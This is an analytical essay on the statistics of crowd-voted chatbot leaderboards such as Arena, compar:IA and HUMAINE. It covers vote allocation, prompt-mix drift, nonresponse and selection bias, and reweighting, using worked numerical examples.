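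A two-point gap is much harder to detect, because the total error in the win rate has to be below 0.09 percentage points. A shared influence that typically moves the win rate by 0.1 percentage points would prevent a reliable result.

Lee found almost no correlation among votes on the same prompt, but more than 99.9% of the prompts had only one vote on a given pair, so Lee could hardly have found any. Correlation among votes by the same person is harder to check. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that the Arena data it uses doesn't identify voters, and one person may have voted many times.

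### Should several people judge the same prompt?

If the aim is to estimate the average win rate from a fixed number of votes, a vote on a new prompt is always at least as useful as another vote on an old one.

Let θ(x) be the share of users who would prefer Model B's answer to prompt x. The platform draws m prompts at random and collects k votes on each, so n = mk. By the law of total variance, the variance of the average is

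(k × V_between + V_within) / n.

V_between is the variance of θ(x) across prompts. V_within is the average of θ(x)(1 − θ(x)), which measures how much users disagree about the same prompt. Extra votes on a prompt average out this disagreement, but they can't correct for an unusual set of prompts. For a fixed total number of votes, the variance is therefore smallest at k = 1. Repeated votes do equally well only if every prompt has the same win rate.

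For example, suppose Model B wins 50% of votes on half of all prompts and 90% on the other half. V_between is 0.04 and V_within is (0.25 + 0.09)/2 = 0.17. With 1,000 votes on 1,000 prompts, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points. With ten votes on each of 100 prompts, it is 2.4 points. At ten votes per prompt, the platform would need about 2,700 votes to match the first design's standard error.

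Repeated judgments are useful for other questions. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) looked for the best split between items and raters in tests where the raters' behaviour matters. For one measure of error on DICES, a set of chatbot conversations rated for safety by many people, the best number of raters per item was 40 under one model of the raters and 100 under another.

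Repeating prompts is also the only direct way to separate the variance due to prompts from the variance due to disagreement among users. With one vote per prompt, the platform can measure only their sum, 0.21.

### What sorting prompts into types can save

Now suppose the platform can tell the two halves of the prompts apart. Half are requests for advice, on which Model B wins 50% of votes, and half are coding questions, on which it wins 90%. Its average win rate is 70%, and the variance per vote depends on how the platform uses this information.

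- If it ignores the types, the variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.
- If exactly half the votes come from each type, the variance is 0.17, because the mix can no longer vary by chance. This is proportional stratification.
- If it can choose the prompts, it should collect votes in proportion to each type's standard deviation, which is 0.5 for advice and 0.3 for coding. It then takes 62.5% of its votes on advice, and the variance is (½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.3)² = 0.16.

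The number of votes needed for a given precision is proportional to this variance. Proportional stratification saves 19% and the best allocation saves 24%.

An arena can't require half its users to ask for advice, but it can reweight the votes afterwards. Suppose 540 of 1,000 votes are on requests for advice and 460 are on coding questions, with win rates of exactly 50% and 90%. The raw average is 68.4%, while weighting the two types equally gives 70%. With this many votes, the variance is almost the same as if the platform had fixed the shares in advance. Choosing the prompts would only reduce the variance per vote from 0.17 to 0.16, a further 6%.

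To do this, the platform has to classify the prompts and know the true shares. It can estimate the shares from all the prompts users send to the site, which far outnumber the votes on one pair. If it used the 54% and 46% from this pair's own votes, it would get the raw average again. The target is still the users' mix of prompts; reweighting to a different mix is a separate problem.

For close models, the advantage of choosing the prompts can vanish entirely. The table shows the variance per vote for two equally common types.

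| Win rates on the two types | Ignoring types | Sorting votes afterwards | Best choice of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 90% | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| 48% and 52% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 30% and 70% | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 50% and 100% | 0.19 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |

In the second row, the two types of prompt are so alike that sorting by type barely reduces the number of votes needed. In the third, the models are even overall, but each is stronger on a different type. Sorting helps there, but votes are equally variable on both types, so the platform has no reason to favour either. In the last row, choosing the prompts greatly reduces the number of votes needed, because voters all agree about one type and it needs hardly any votes. But the stronger model wins 75% of its battles overall, so its lead is easy to detect even without choosing the prompts.

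### Lee's theorem on dividing votes among prompt types

Lee studied how to divide votes among prompt types when the goal is to detect whether two models differ at all. Prompt type i makes up a share w_i of the prompts and has a margin δ_i. The evidence in one vote is roughly proportional to the squared margin, so Lee measures the total signal as

μ₂ = Σ w_i δ_i².

The signal is diffuse if the types have similar margins and concentrated if a few types account for most of it. If every type has the same margin, each vote provides the same amount of evidence, so moving votes from one type to another gains nothing.

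The main theorem covers any way of dividing B votes among the types, including methods that adapt to earlier results. If type i receives N_i votes, the chance of a false alarm plus the worst-case chance of missing a real difference is at least

½ exp(−C μ₂ Λ),

where C is a constant and Λ is the expected value of the smallest N_i/w_i. Take two equally common types and 1,000 votes. If each type gets 500, both ratios are 500/0.5 = 1,000. If one type gets 800 votes and the other 200, the smaller ratio is 200/0.5 = 400, so the guarantee is only as good as for 400 evenly divided votes. Dividing votes in proportion to how common each type is makes the smallest ratio as large as possible. This makes proportional allocation minimax-optimal, meaning that no other method has a better worst case, apart from a constant factor.

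An arena gets roughly this allocation because users send each type of prompt in proportion to its share. But the theorem doesn't rule out a useful reduction in votes. It holds only up to a constant factor, so the number could still fall by 19% or even by half. The bound also covers only the worst case, in which the whole difference between the models lies in the type that received the fewest votes relative to its share.

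That worst case is a concentrated signal, although Lee presents the theorem as a result about diffuse ones. The conclusion about diffuse signals is still correct, but it follows from the simpler point that equal margins make every vote equally informative. The theorem instead supports spreading votes to match the distribution of prompts when an evaluator doesn't know where two models differ.

The theorem also concerns a test of whether two models tie on every type of prompt, whereas a leaderboard ranks them by overall performance. Two models can tie overall but split the votes 30–70 on one type of prompt and 70–30 on another. Enough votes would show that these models differ, but not which should rank higher.

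#### The two-stage exception

If the signal is concentrated, an evaluator who can choose the prompt type can do better by searching for the types that matter:

1. Collect a small, equal number of votes on every type. Lee recommends at least ten times the natural logarithm of the number of types.
2. Keep the 10–30% of types with the largest estimated squared margins.
3. Spend the remaining votes on those types, and test for a difference using only these later votes.

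Suppose there are ten equally common types of prompt, and Model B wins 80% of the time on one and 50% on the rest. The first stage takes about 23 votes per type, or 230 in all. The squared margin (the win rate minus 50%, squared) is 0.09 on the type where the models differ and averages 0.009 across all ten, so a vote on that type gives about ten times as much evidence of a difference as a vote on a random type.

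This evidence applies only to the selected type. If Model B won 80% on that type and 46% on each of the other nine, its overall win rate would be 49.4%, so Model A should rank higher. With 23 votes per type, the first stage would probably not reveal those small deficits. To learn which model is better on average, the platform still needs votes on the other types.

In Lee's simulations, the two-stage method detected concentrated signals more often than proportional allocation with the same number of votes. It did worse when the signal was diffuse, because it had used some of its votes to search for a concentration that wasn't there.

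### How often are models this close?

Lee examined 34 pairs of models in Chatbot Arena data, each with at least 200 non-tied votes. Six of the pairs, or 17.6%, had margins of at most 0.10. The median margin among those six was 0.072, which takes about 506 votes to detect. Most of the other pairs were easy to separate. The median margin across all 34 was 0.321, equivalent to an 82% win rate, and 26 votes are enough to detect it.

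The 17.6% figure is a poor guide to today's leading models. With 34 pairs, the 95% interval runs from about 8% to 34%. Pairs with many votes also aren't a random selection, as Lee notes that comparisons with a clear winner tended to attract more votes. A margin of 0.10 corresponds to 70 Arena points, and the top 30 models on IT之家's November list were within 45 points of one another, so their scores imply margins below 0.10 for all 435 pairs among them.

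The share of pairs with margins of at most 0.10 is also higher on BigCodeArena (27 of 66, or 41%), where users can run both models' code before they vote. Some of these margins were estimated from as few as ten votes.

Discarding ties makes the margins look larger. Suppose a model wins 48 of 100 battles, loses 32 and ties 20. Its margin is 0.10 among decisive votes but 0.08 if ties count as half wins. Lee puts the smaller margin into the same formula, which raises the requirement from 263 decisive votes to 411 votes in total. This overstates the number of votes needed, because counting ties as half wins also lowers the variance of the scores. Accounting for the lower variance gives a total of 329 votes, of which 263 would be decisive.

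Ties were more common between close models, at a median of 21.1% of votes compared with 11.4% across all pairs. Arena's published scores count ties as half wins, so at a tie rate of 21%, detecting a two-point gap takes about 250,000 votes instead of 317,000.

### Replaying the two-stage method on real votes

Lee then tested the two-stage method by drawing from stored votes. Chatbot Arena prompts seldom appear twice for the same pair of models, so Lee grouped them into coarse types, for example by language. The method didn't improve detection on average and sometimes made it worse.

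This result applies only to those groupings. Language may be a weak predictor of which model will win, and finer types could be more useful. In Chiang and colleagues' comparison of GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b-chat, GPT-4's margin was 0.467 on Python game programming but only 0.033 on movie recommendations. If those were the only two types and equally common, programming would account for more than 99% of the signal as Lee measures it. But the two models were very unequal and another model was the judge, so this example doesn't show that the signal is as concentrated for close pairs.

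MT-bench has several human judgments per question, so Lee could treat every question as its own type. Across 15 pairs, the two-stage method raised the average chance of detecting a difference from 6.7% to 8.1%. Most pairs showed no improvement, and the largest gain was 17.5 percentage points. Both averages are barely above the 5% false-alarm rate for identical models. With so few votes, the replay can't show much about how the method would perform in a properly sized study.

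Lee also argues that curated questions make models easier to separate, and reports that variance between prompts was about 1.5 times as high in Arena as in MT-bench. That comparison is unreliable because when a prompt has one vote, its observed win rate is either 0% or 100%, so any disagreement among users looks like a difference between prompts. This is why the reported variance within Arena prompts is zero.

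Other results on curated questions conflict. At 50 votes per pair, MT-bench separated models more clearly than Arena did. But in the main comparison, the median margin was smaller on MT-bench (0.285) than on Arena (0.321), as was the 10th-percentile margin. The two datasets also had different numbers of pairs, so some of these differences may come from which models were compared.

### Why other methods report much larger savings

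Zhou and colleagues reported much larger reductions, but they were looking for one good model among many and rarely had to distinguish between models only about two points apart.

They also had a finite list of examples. Once evaluators have measured a model on all 805 AlpacaEval examples, they know the model's average on that list exactly. An arena is meant to estimate the average over everything users might ask, so some sampling error remains however many prompts have arrived.

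The evaluator's ability to predict the results also matters. Lee's two-stage method must use votes to find the informative types, whereas the method of Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues has a language model guess which prompts will be informative. In the example with win rates of 50% and 90%, their formula implies that even an evaluator who knew every prompt's win rate could save only about 15% of the votes when the required certainty is high. Sorting the votes afterwards saved 19% in the same example, though for a different kind of test.

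The much larger savings in their ranking experiments also came from skipping most pairs of models and stopping early on lopsided ones. A pair with an 82% win rate needs only a few dozen votes, so collecting a fixed several hundred for every pair wastes most of the votes on a pair like this. When two models are nearly tied, their method saves votes partly by accepting a higher risk of ranking the two in the wrong order.

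## What do the scores mean when users choose the prompts, the models and whether to vote?

An arena score describes what a site's visitors preferred, on the prompts they brought and in the battles they voted on. When the platform picks the models at random, all the models available at the time are compared on the same mix of users and prompts. The comparison is fair for that mix, but the mix may differ from ordinary chatbot use. What users do after reading the answers, such as leaving without voting, can still skew the scores. When users pick the models themselves, nothing ensures that the models are compared on the same mix.

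### The prompts people bring

Chiang and colleagues grouped the prompts in Chatbot Arena's January 2024 data by meaning and found 600 clusters, on subjects including poetry, coding, mathematics and medicine. The largest held about 1% of the prompts. The prompts were therefore varied, but they could still include far more coding, for example, than people ask for elsewhere. Chiang and colleagues warned that data from their chat page might not reflect how people use models in specialised fields or inside commercial products.

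Those figures are nearly three years old, and Arena has since changed the mix by counting battles that begin inside direct chats. More recent figures come from compar:IA, an arena that the French government opened to the public in October 2024. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) reported in *compar:IA* that the arena had collected over 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes by February 2026. About 89% of the prompts were in French, compared with 1.5% of the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, an earlier collection from Chatbot Arena's founders.

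Prompts from recruited participants are a useful comparison. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, an evaluation run by Prolific, a company that finds participants for paid studies. HUMAINE's participants also chose their own topics.

| Subject | compar:IA, share of topic labels | HUMAINE, share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 17.7% | 8.1% (technology only) |
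| Arts | 4.7% | 7.5% |
| Health and medicine | 3.2% | 12.9% |
| Food and cooking | 2.5% | 7.6% |

The categories don't match exactly, and the participants lived in different countries, so only the large differences mean much. Health was the most common subject in HUMAINE but came twelfth in compar:IA, where education came second with 14.3%. Termignon and colleagues suspect that schools account for some of education's share. PIX, a French platform that teaches and certifies digital skills, has built compar:IA into its course on AI and expected more than 1.5 million students to use it in 2026.

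People may also write different prompts because they know they are comparing models. Termignon and colleagues suggest that arena visitors often want to test the models, so they send shorter and simpler prompts than they would for a real task. They add that compar:IA's publicity may encourage questions about French language and culture. They don't count these prompts, so the size of the effect is unknown, but even a moderate number could change a ranking. Suppose Model A wins 45% of its battles against Model B on real tasks and 60% on short test questions. Model A wins 46.5% overall and ranks below Model B if a tenth of the prompts are test questions, but wins 52.5% and ranks above it if half are.

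Confidential work is probably scarce on both sites. compar:IA publishes its prompts, and Termignon and colleagues think this discourages people from entering legal, medical or company documents. Before publication, the team also removes conversations that seem to contain personal data, about 5% of the total. Arena advises its users to leave out sensitive information. A law firm choosing a model to review contracts therefore can't assume that the overall ranking applies to its work.

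Little is known about how difficult the prompts are. Petrova and colleagues had a language model rate the HUMAINE conversations, and it judged that 92.6% had achieved their purpose. When both models can do what the user asks, the vote has to depend on something else, such as tone or the amount of detail. Chiang and colleagues had to select challenging prompts from each cluster of Arena prompts to build a harder test. These prompts separated the leading commercial models from the best open ones more clearly than MT-bench did.

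### The people who vote

Chiang and colleagues expected most of their voters to be hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying out new language models. Termignon and colleagues describe a similar bias towards people already interested in AI or digital tools. Neither group measured this bias. compar:IA collects no information about age, occupation or education, so that people can start without an account.

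Unrepresentative voters could still be good judges. To check, Chiang and colleagues took 160 battles between GPT-4 Turbo and a weaker model, either Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5 Turbo. Graduate students at Berkeley, serving as experts, judged the same answers without knowing which model wrote them. They spent three to five minutes on each battle and checked facts with a search engine. They agreed with the original voters in 72.8–83.1% of cases.

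Two people would often agree on these battles by chance, because GPT-4 Turbo won most of them. Against Llama-2-13B, voters chose GPT-4 Turbo 81.2% of the time and the first expert chose it 89.4% of the time. If their choices were unrelated, they would still agree in 0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106 = 74.6% of battles. The last column of the table gives this chance agreement for each comparison, leaving ties aside.

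| GPT-4 Turbo's opponent | Judges compared | Actual agreement | Agreement by coincidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | Voters and expert 1 | 72.8% | 74.6% |
| Llama-2-13B | Voters and expert 2 | 77.8% | 73.0% |
| Llama-2-13B | Experts 1 and 2 | 89.8% | 79.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Voters and expert 1 | 73.8% | 67.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Voters and expert 2 | 83.1% | 70.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Experts 1 and 2 | 79.4% | 75.6% |

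In three of the four comparisons with voters, agreement was 5 to 12 percentage points higher than coincidence would produce, and in the fourth it was slightly lower. With so few battles, a difference of a few points could be chance. The votes seem to carry information about which answer is better, but much less than "72–83% agreement" suggests.

Voters and experts all preferred GPT-4 Turbo to Llama-2-13B overall, but the experts preferred it by more. Its win rate among voters corresponds to a lead of 254 Arena points, and its win rates among the experts correspond to leads of 329 and 370. Chiang and colleagues attributed the gap mostly to voters who made mistakes or missed factual errors, but some voters may have known better than the experts what their own prompts called for. The test also provides little evidence about today's leading models, which are much closer together than GPT-4 Turbo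 and Llama-2-13B were.

Voters also disagree with one another, and an average score doesn't show this. HUMAINE collected judgments on 28 models from 23,404 people in the US and the UK. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first in the US and second in the UK among people aged 18–34, but fifth and tenth among those aged 55 and over.

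Some of this movement must be noise. Each of the 22 groups made between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, or roughly 130 to 190 per model, which is too few to rank closely matched models reliably. But the political and ethnic groups were about as large as the age groups, and their rankings moved only half as much, so age probably matters. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) also found disagreement between groups in LMArena's data by measuring how often two groups preferred opposite models in the same pair.

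### Two populations that produce the same votes

More votes don't always reveal such disagreement. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six models, A to F, and two possible populations of users. Each row shows how one group ranks the models, from best to worst.

| Population | Share of users | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Divided | 60% | A B C D E F |
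| Divided | 40% | F E D C B A |
| Mixed | 10% | A B C F D E |
| Mixed | 10% | C B D F E A |
| Mixed | 10% | C D A F B E |
| Mixed | 10% | A E B F D C |
| Mixed | 10% | B E D F A C |
| Mixed | 10% | A D E F C B |
| Mixed | 10% | A D E F B C |
| Mixed | 10% | B C E F A D |
| Mixed | 10% | B C E F D A |
| Mixed | 10% | A C D F E B |

For each of the 15 pairs, 60% of users in both populations prefer the model that comes earlier in the alphabet. A Bradley-Terry fit therefore ranks the models A, B, C, D, E, F in both populations.

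Suppose each user tries the top three models and keeps the one they like best. In the mixed population, everyone's favourite is A, B or C, so the ranking serves all users well. In the divided population, A, B and C are the three worst models for 40% of users, and recommending A, B and F instead would give everyone their favourite. F is last on the leaderboard in both cases, but recommending it would help only in the divided population.

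If each person votes once, the platform can't determine which population it has, even with an unlimited number of votes. Two votes from the same person can help if the platform can link them. Suppose the platform asks the users who prefer A to B to compare C with D. All of them would choose C in the divided population, but only half would in the mixed population. In the January 2024 data, users had cast an average of 2.7 votes each.

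Haghtalab and colleagues want a ranking whose top places represent every large group, and they use a condition called local stability. A list of k models is locally stable unless more than 1/k of users prefer the same outside model to every model on the list. The list A, B, C fails in the divided population because 40% of users prefer F to all three, which is above the 33% limit. It passes in the mixed population because nobody prefers an outside model to all three.

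Their method asks each user for a number of comparisons that grows roughly in proportion to k. In theory, it can guarantee that at most about 16/k of users prefer any one outside model to the whole list. For a list of 16 models or fewer, that limit is at least 100%, so it guarantees nothing. The method did much better in experiments based on LMArena data, while the ordinary Bradley-Terry ranking could break the condition. The theory also assumes that a user always prefers the same model in a given pair, so someone who likes one model for code and another for poems has to count as two types of user.

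### Battles that end without a vote

Many compar:IA conversations end without a recorded preference. The French Ministry of Culture's *Jeux de données compar:IA* listed 410,000 conversations and 149,000 votes in mid-2026, so about 36% of conversations ended in a vote. Users can instead react to individual messages, and they did so 92,800 times. According to the Mozilla Data Collective, which also distributes the data, votes cover conversations without such reactions. Even if every reaction came from a different conversation, about 41% of conversations would have no feedback. Counting each pair of answers separately, the ministry reports about 208,000 preferences for more than 675,000 pairs, or about 31%.

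If users abandon battles for reasons unrelated to the models or the prompts, the missing votes only shrink the sample. Suppose instead that users vote less often on some kinds of prompt. In the earlier example, Model B wins 50% of battles on advice and 90% on equally common coding prompts, for a true average of 70%. If 40% of advice-seekers vote but only 20% of programmers do, perhaps because they leave to run the code, 1,000 battles produce 200 votes on advice and 100 on code. Model B's observed win rate is then (100 + 90) / 300, or 63.3%. The platform still has the prompts from the abandoned battles, so it could reweight the votes to match the mix of prompts across all battles.

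It's harder to deal with users who vote more often when they prefer a particular model. Let r_A be the chance that someone who prefers A's answer votes, and r_B the same for B. Then

observed odds of A beating B = true odds × r_A / r_B.

Suppose two models, A and B, are equally good, but people vote 36% of the time when they prefer A and 30% of the time when they prefer B. If people prefer each model in 500 of 1,000 battles, the platform gets 180 votes for A and 150 for B. A appears to win 54.5% of the time, which gives it a false lead of 32 Arena points. That is more than the gap between first and tenth place on Text Arena at the end of November 2026.

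This error would not show up as a poor fit to the Bradley-Terry model. If users who prefer model i vote at rate r_i, the observed votes still fit Bradley-Terry perfectly, but model i's strength shifts from ξ_i to ξ_i + ln r_i. The confidence intervals could be narrow and still be centered on the wrong scores. Reweighting by prompt wouldn't correct them, because voting depends on the user's preference, which isn't recorded when the user doesn't vote. The platform would need separate evidence about the people who left, which it could get by, for example, persuading a random sample of them to vote.

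Nobody has shown that voting rates differ this way on Arena or compar:IA. The example shows only that a modest difference would be enough to reorder the leading models.

### Votes in bad faith

Some votes may be dishonest. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), a study made with Chatbot Arena's developers, tested this risk on an offline copy of the leaderboard. Without adequate defences, someone who could recognise a model's answers could move that model several places with a few hundred to a few thousand dishonest votes. At the time, the developers knew of no such attempt on the real site.

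The site already had protection against automated voting, limits on how fast people could vote, and checks for malicious users. Its developers were adding logins and more bot tests. These measures make an attack more expensive but also make voting less convenient for honest users. compar:IA doesn't require an account, which attracts more of the general public but makes it harder to tell whether one person has voted many times.

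A platform can also look for suspicious voting patterns. Chiang and colleagues compared each user's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models and flagged users whose votes differed more than chance would plausibly explain. They tried this on 25 users whose prompts were repetitive or meaningless and 25 normal ones. At one setting, the test caught 13 of the 25 bad users and wrongly flagged one normal user. It missed some bad users because they behaved normally part of the time.

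Such a test can't distinguish dishonesty from unusual taste. An honest person who keeps choosing answers that few others like will eventually look suspicious. If a platform removes everyone who disagrees with the majority, its leaderboard will show more agreement than really exists.

Close rankings can be fragile even when every vote is honest. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) reports that removing a few votes can change which models are at the top. The same problem appeared in arenas for images, web design and search. Such changes are expected when a point or two separates the leading models, and missing or dishonest votes then have more influence than their numbers suggest.

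### When users pick the models

In a battle, the platform draws the models after the user has written the prompt, so a programmer is no more likely than a poet to get a particular pair. This isn't true when users pick the pair themselves, because they know what they want to ask and have heard which models are good at that kind of prompt.

Suppose 1,000 users bring coding prompts and 1,000 bring writing prompts. Because model A has a good reputation for code, 9% of the programmers choose to compare it with model B, but only 1% of the writers do.

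| | Coding | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| A's true win rate against B | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Users who pick A and B | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Expected votes for A | 72 | 4 | 76 |

A would win about 60% of its battles against B if pairs were random, a lead of 70 Arena points, but it wins 76% when users pick the pairs, a lead of 200 points. The lead grows because battles between A and B have a different mix of prompts from the site as a whole, even though nobody voted dishonestly and neither model has improved.

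Weighting could correct this if the platform knew the chance of each choice. A coding vote would get a weight of 1/0.09 and a writing vote a weight of 1/0.01, so both types would count equally and A's expected win rate would return to 60%. But ten writing votes would then carry half the total weight, and the standard error of A's estimated win rate would be 8.0 percentage points, compared with 4.9 for 100 votes from random pairs.

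In practice, the platform has to estimate these chances from users' behaviour, and users' choices may depend on things it can't see. For example, people who like brief answers might pick a model known for brevity, whatever their prompt is about. Their votes would then overstate how much other users like that model, even if the platform sorted the prompts correctly.

Reweighting can't help if a group never compares a pair of models. If no writer compares A with B, the probability of that comparison among writers is zero, and its weight would be 1/0. Suppose A wins 80% of the coding votes. With no votes on writing, its win rate there could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the average of the two could be anywhere from 40% to 90%. More coding votes won't narrow that range, and an indirect estimate through a third model would depend on the Bradley-Terry assumption.

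Reputation can also affect the vote itself when users see the models' names. If two models are equally good but one voter in ten always chooses the more famous one, the famous model wins 55% of the time and leads by 35 rating points. Hiding the names during voting prevents this, but it doesn't remove reputation's effect on which pair the user picked.

Arena avoids both problems by keeping Side by Side votes out of its public ranking. It is less clear whether compar:IA does the same. Cnam's *Compar :IA pour discuter avec deux modèles d'IA et croiser leurs réponses* (2025), a guide from a French higher-education institution, explains that users can select both models by hand. They then know which two models they are comparing, but the site doesn't reveal which one wrote each answer until they have voted. compar:IA's *From votes to a leaderboard* states that the ranking uses all votes and reactions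 from blind comparisons since the launch, but doesn't mention whether hand-picked pairs are included. If they are, the ranking could have the bias in the example, and the size of that bias would depend on how many people use the manual option.

### Recruiting the voters instead

HUMAINE shows what changes when the evaluator recruits the voters and requires them to finish.

| | Arena, battle mode | compar:IA | HUMAINE |
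|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | Visitors | Visitors, many from schools | Recruited by age, ethnicity and politics |
| Pay | None | None | £9 an hour |
| Prompts | User | User | User |
| Models | Platform draws them | Platform draws them, or user picks | Platform chooses the pair |
| Vote | Optional | Optional | Part of the paid task |

Participants sent the same messages to two anonymous models and had to continue for at least three turns. They then compared the models on four qualities and chose an overall winner, with ties allowed. A language model checked for careless messages and warned people who sent them. Participants were removed after three warnings, which happened to fewer than 1.6% of them. The analysis estimated how each group's preferences differed from the average and weighted the groups to match census data.

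This gives the scores a clearer meaning, since they refer to a known population instead of whoever visits a website. It also greatly reduces abandoned battles. But the weights cover only the characteristics that Petrova and colleagues measured, which didn't include education, income or gender. People who join a paid research panel may also differ from others of the same age and politics, and both countries are English-speaking.

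Cost is one good reason to use volunteers despite these problems. A HUMAINE session took about 15 minutes, which comes to £2.25 in pay. At that price, Text Arena's 12,500 daily votes would cost about £28,000 a day. A HUMAINE session provides more information than a single vote because it includes a longer conversation and five judgments, but few organisations could afford millions of sessions.

Volunteers may also bring more realistic prompts. Someone who comes to an arena for help with a letter has a real need, while a paid participant has to think of something to discuss. In HUMAINE, 71.5% of conversations were requests for information. Termignon and colleagues argue that compar:IA's data better reflect spontaneous use because users receive no pay or prizes. This argument is weaker for visitors who come only to test the models or because a teacher told them to.

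The choice also depends on whose preferences matter. A government choosing a chatbot for all its citizens should care about people who rarely use one, so a sample that matches the census is appropriate. A company selling to enthusiasts may learn more from Arena's visitors. Arena defends open participation by arguing that evaluations should reflect people's real experience and "not just expert opinion". But letting anyone contribute doesn't ensure that different groups contribute in proportion to their numbers.

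Recruiting the voters doesn't give the evaluator control over the examples, and this limited what HUMAINE could measure. When participants compared models on trust, ethics and safety, 65% of the judgments were ties, compared with 10% for the overall winner. The models may have been equally safe, or the conversations may not have tested their safety. Someone asking about football or a recipe seldom gives a model the chance to behave unethically. Petrova and colleagues concluded that measuring such qualities requires specially designed scenarios, which means the evaluator has to choose what people ask.

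## Are scores comparable when prompts change and models are shown unequally?

Two identical models can get very different scores if users judge them at different times. Suppose models A and B are identical, and each has 1,000 battles against model C. At first, users mostly ask for things that all three models do equally well, so A and B win 50% of their battles. Later, users ask for more code, which C writes badly, and A and B win 80%. If the platform gives A most of its battles early and B most of its battles late, B will get a higher score than A.

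| | Early battles | Late battles | Expected wins | Win rate | Lead over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 900 | 100 | 450 + 80 = 530 | 53% | 21 points |
| Model B | 100 | 900 | 50 + 720 = 770 | 77% | 210 points |

B scores 189 points higher than A, even though the two models are identical. Giving each pair of models equal weight doesn't change this, because both pairs already have 1,000 votes. Direct battles between A and B would reduce the gap, since users would split their votes evenly. But even with all three pairs weighted equally, the Bradley-Terry fit would still put B 58 points ahead.

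### When does reweighting keep the scores unbiased?

In its newest policy, Arena states that because of its reweighting, "no matter how the sampling probabilities are set, the Arena scores remain unbiased". The example shows that this can't be right if a vote's weight depends only on which two models met. Such weights are enough if at least one of these conditions holds:

- Each pair's win rate stays the same over time.
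- Every pair has its battles spread over time in the same way.

If A and B each had half their battles early and half late, both would win 65% and lead C by 108 points.

The platform could also correct the scores with a different weight, dividing each vote by the chance of drawing its pair at that time. Each period in the example has 1,000 battles, so the platform drew A against C 90% of the time early and 10% of the time late. A's early votes therefore get a weight of 1.11 and its late votes a weight of 10. The two periods then count equally, and A's win rate becomes 65%, the same as B's. This reduces precision, because A's 1,000 votes now give only as much information as about 440 votes spread evenly over time.

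Chiang and colleagues' 2024 formula for win rates would make this correction, because it uses the probability at the time of the battle. But if Arena's current reweighting counts a pair's appearances over the site's whole history, the bias in the example remains. The sample code for LMArena's ranking package doesn't read vote dates, so it can't make the correction.

No weight can make up for a period in which a model had no battles. The platform could instead compare models using only votes from a period they share, or weight votes by type of prompt if each model has some votes on every type. Weighting by prompt type would correct for a growing share of coding prompts but not for a change in users' tastes.

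In July 2026, Arena recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four of its boards using only votes cast on or after 1 July. It did not give a reason in its changelog. If the model had changed, the older votes were for a different system. But if only the prompts had changed, dropping this model's older votes while keeping those of its rivals would make their scores less comparable.

Elo-style scores can adapt to new prompts because they give recent battles more weight. But these scores never settle (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024, *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*). A model that has stopped appearing in battles also keeps its old score.

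### How much have Arena's prompts changed?

The mix of languages on Arena has changed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that prompts in languages other than English grew from 23.9% of the total in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. Chinese reached 16.4% in March 2024, when the site added a Chinese leaderboard, and fell to 6.2% by January 2025. A model tested mainly in March 2024 therefore received more than twice the share of Chinese prompts as one tested ten months later.

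The change in prompts probably affects scores much less than in the example with A and B. A model that wins 60% of its battles on English prompts and 45% on the rest would win 56.4% overall with the April 2023 mix and 53.5% with the January 2025 mix, a drop of 21 Elo points. That would still be enough to change the order of closely matched models.

Arena changed the mix of prompts again in 2026 by counting votes from battles inside direct chats. The experiment with these battles began in March, so models retired before then have no such votes. Arena applies two correction terms to these battles, but neither adjusts for the difference in prompts.

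### Do voters become harder to please?

The people judging the answers may change too. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tested this in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, using Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They kept only models that don't change, such as dated releases (gpt-4-0613, for example) and models with published weights, which left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models. They compared votes on the same pair at different times, so a change in the result couldn't come from newer models replacing older ones.

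For the same pair of models, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share averaged 17.1% over the whole period. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both mid-2023 and 2024, and the share rose in all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

Harsher votes on unchanged models could still have several causes. The table shows how Chen and colleagues tested them. If a cause explained the whole rise, its figure in the last column would be close to zero.

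| Possible cause | Votes compared | Monthly rise in "both are bad", in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Different people joined | Same voter at different times | 1.90 |
| Different people joined | Same voter on the same pair | 2.30 |
| Prompts changed | All votes, adjusted for language, subject and difficulty | 1.63 |
| Prompts changed | Easy English prompts with a single turn | 1.30 |
| Companies ran the models differently | Models whose answers kept the same length | 1.16 |
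| The website changed | Votes between changes to the battle page | 1.03 to 2.61 |

Newcomers were harsher as well. Voters who started a month later were 1.25 points more likely to reject both answers from the same pair. They hadn't voted on Arena before, so Chen and colleagues suggest they had become used to better AI elsewhere. Seeing a strong model in one battle didn't make a voter harsher in the next, which fits a gradual change in standards.

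Arena's models improved over the same months. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against one from May 2023. Yet users rejected both answers in 19.4% of all battles at the start and 20.6% at the end.

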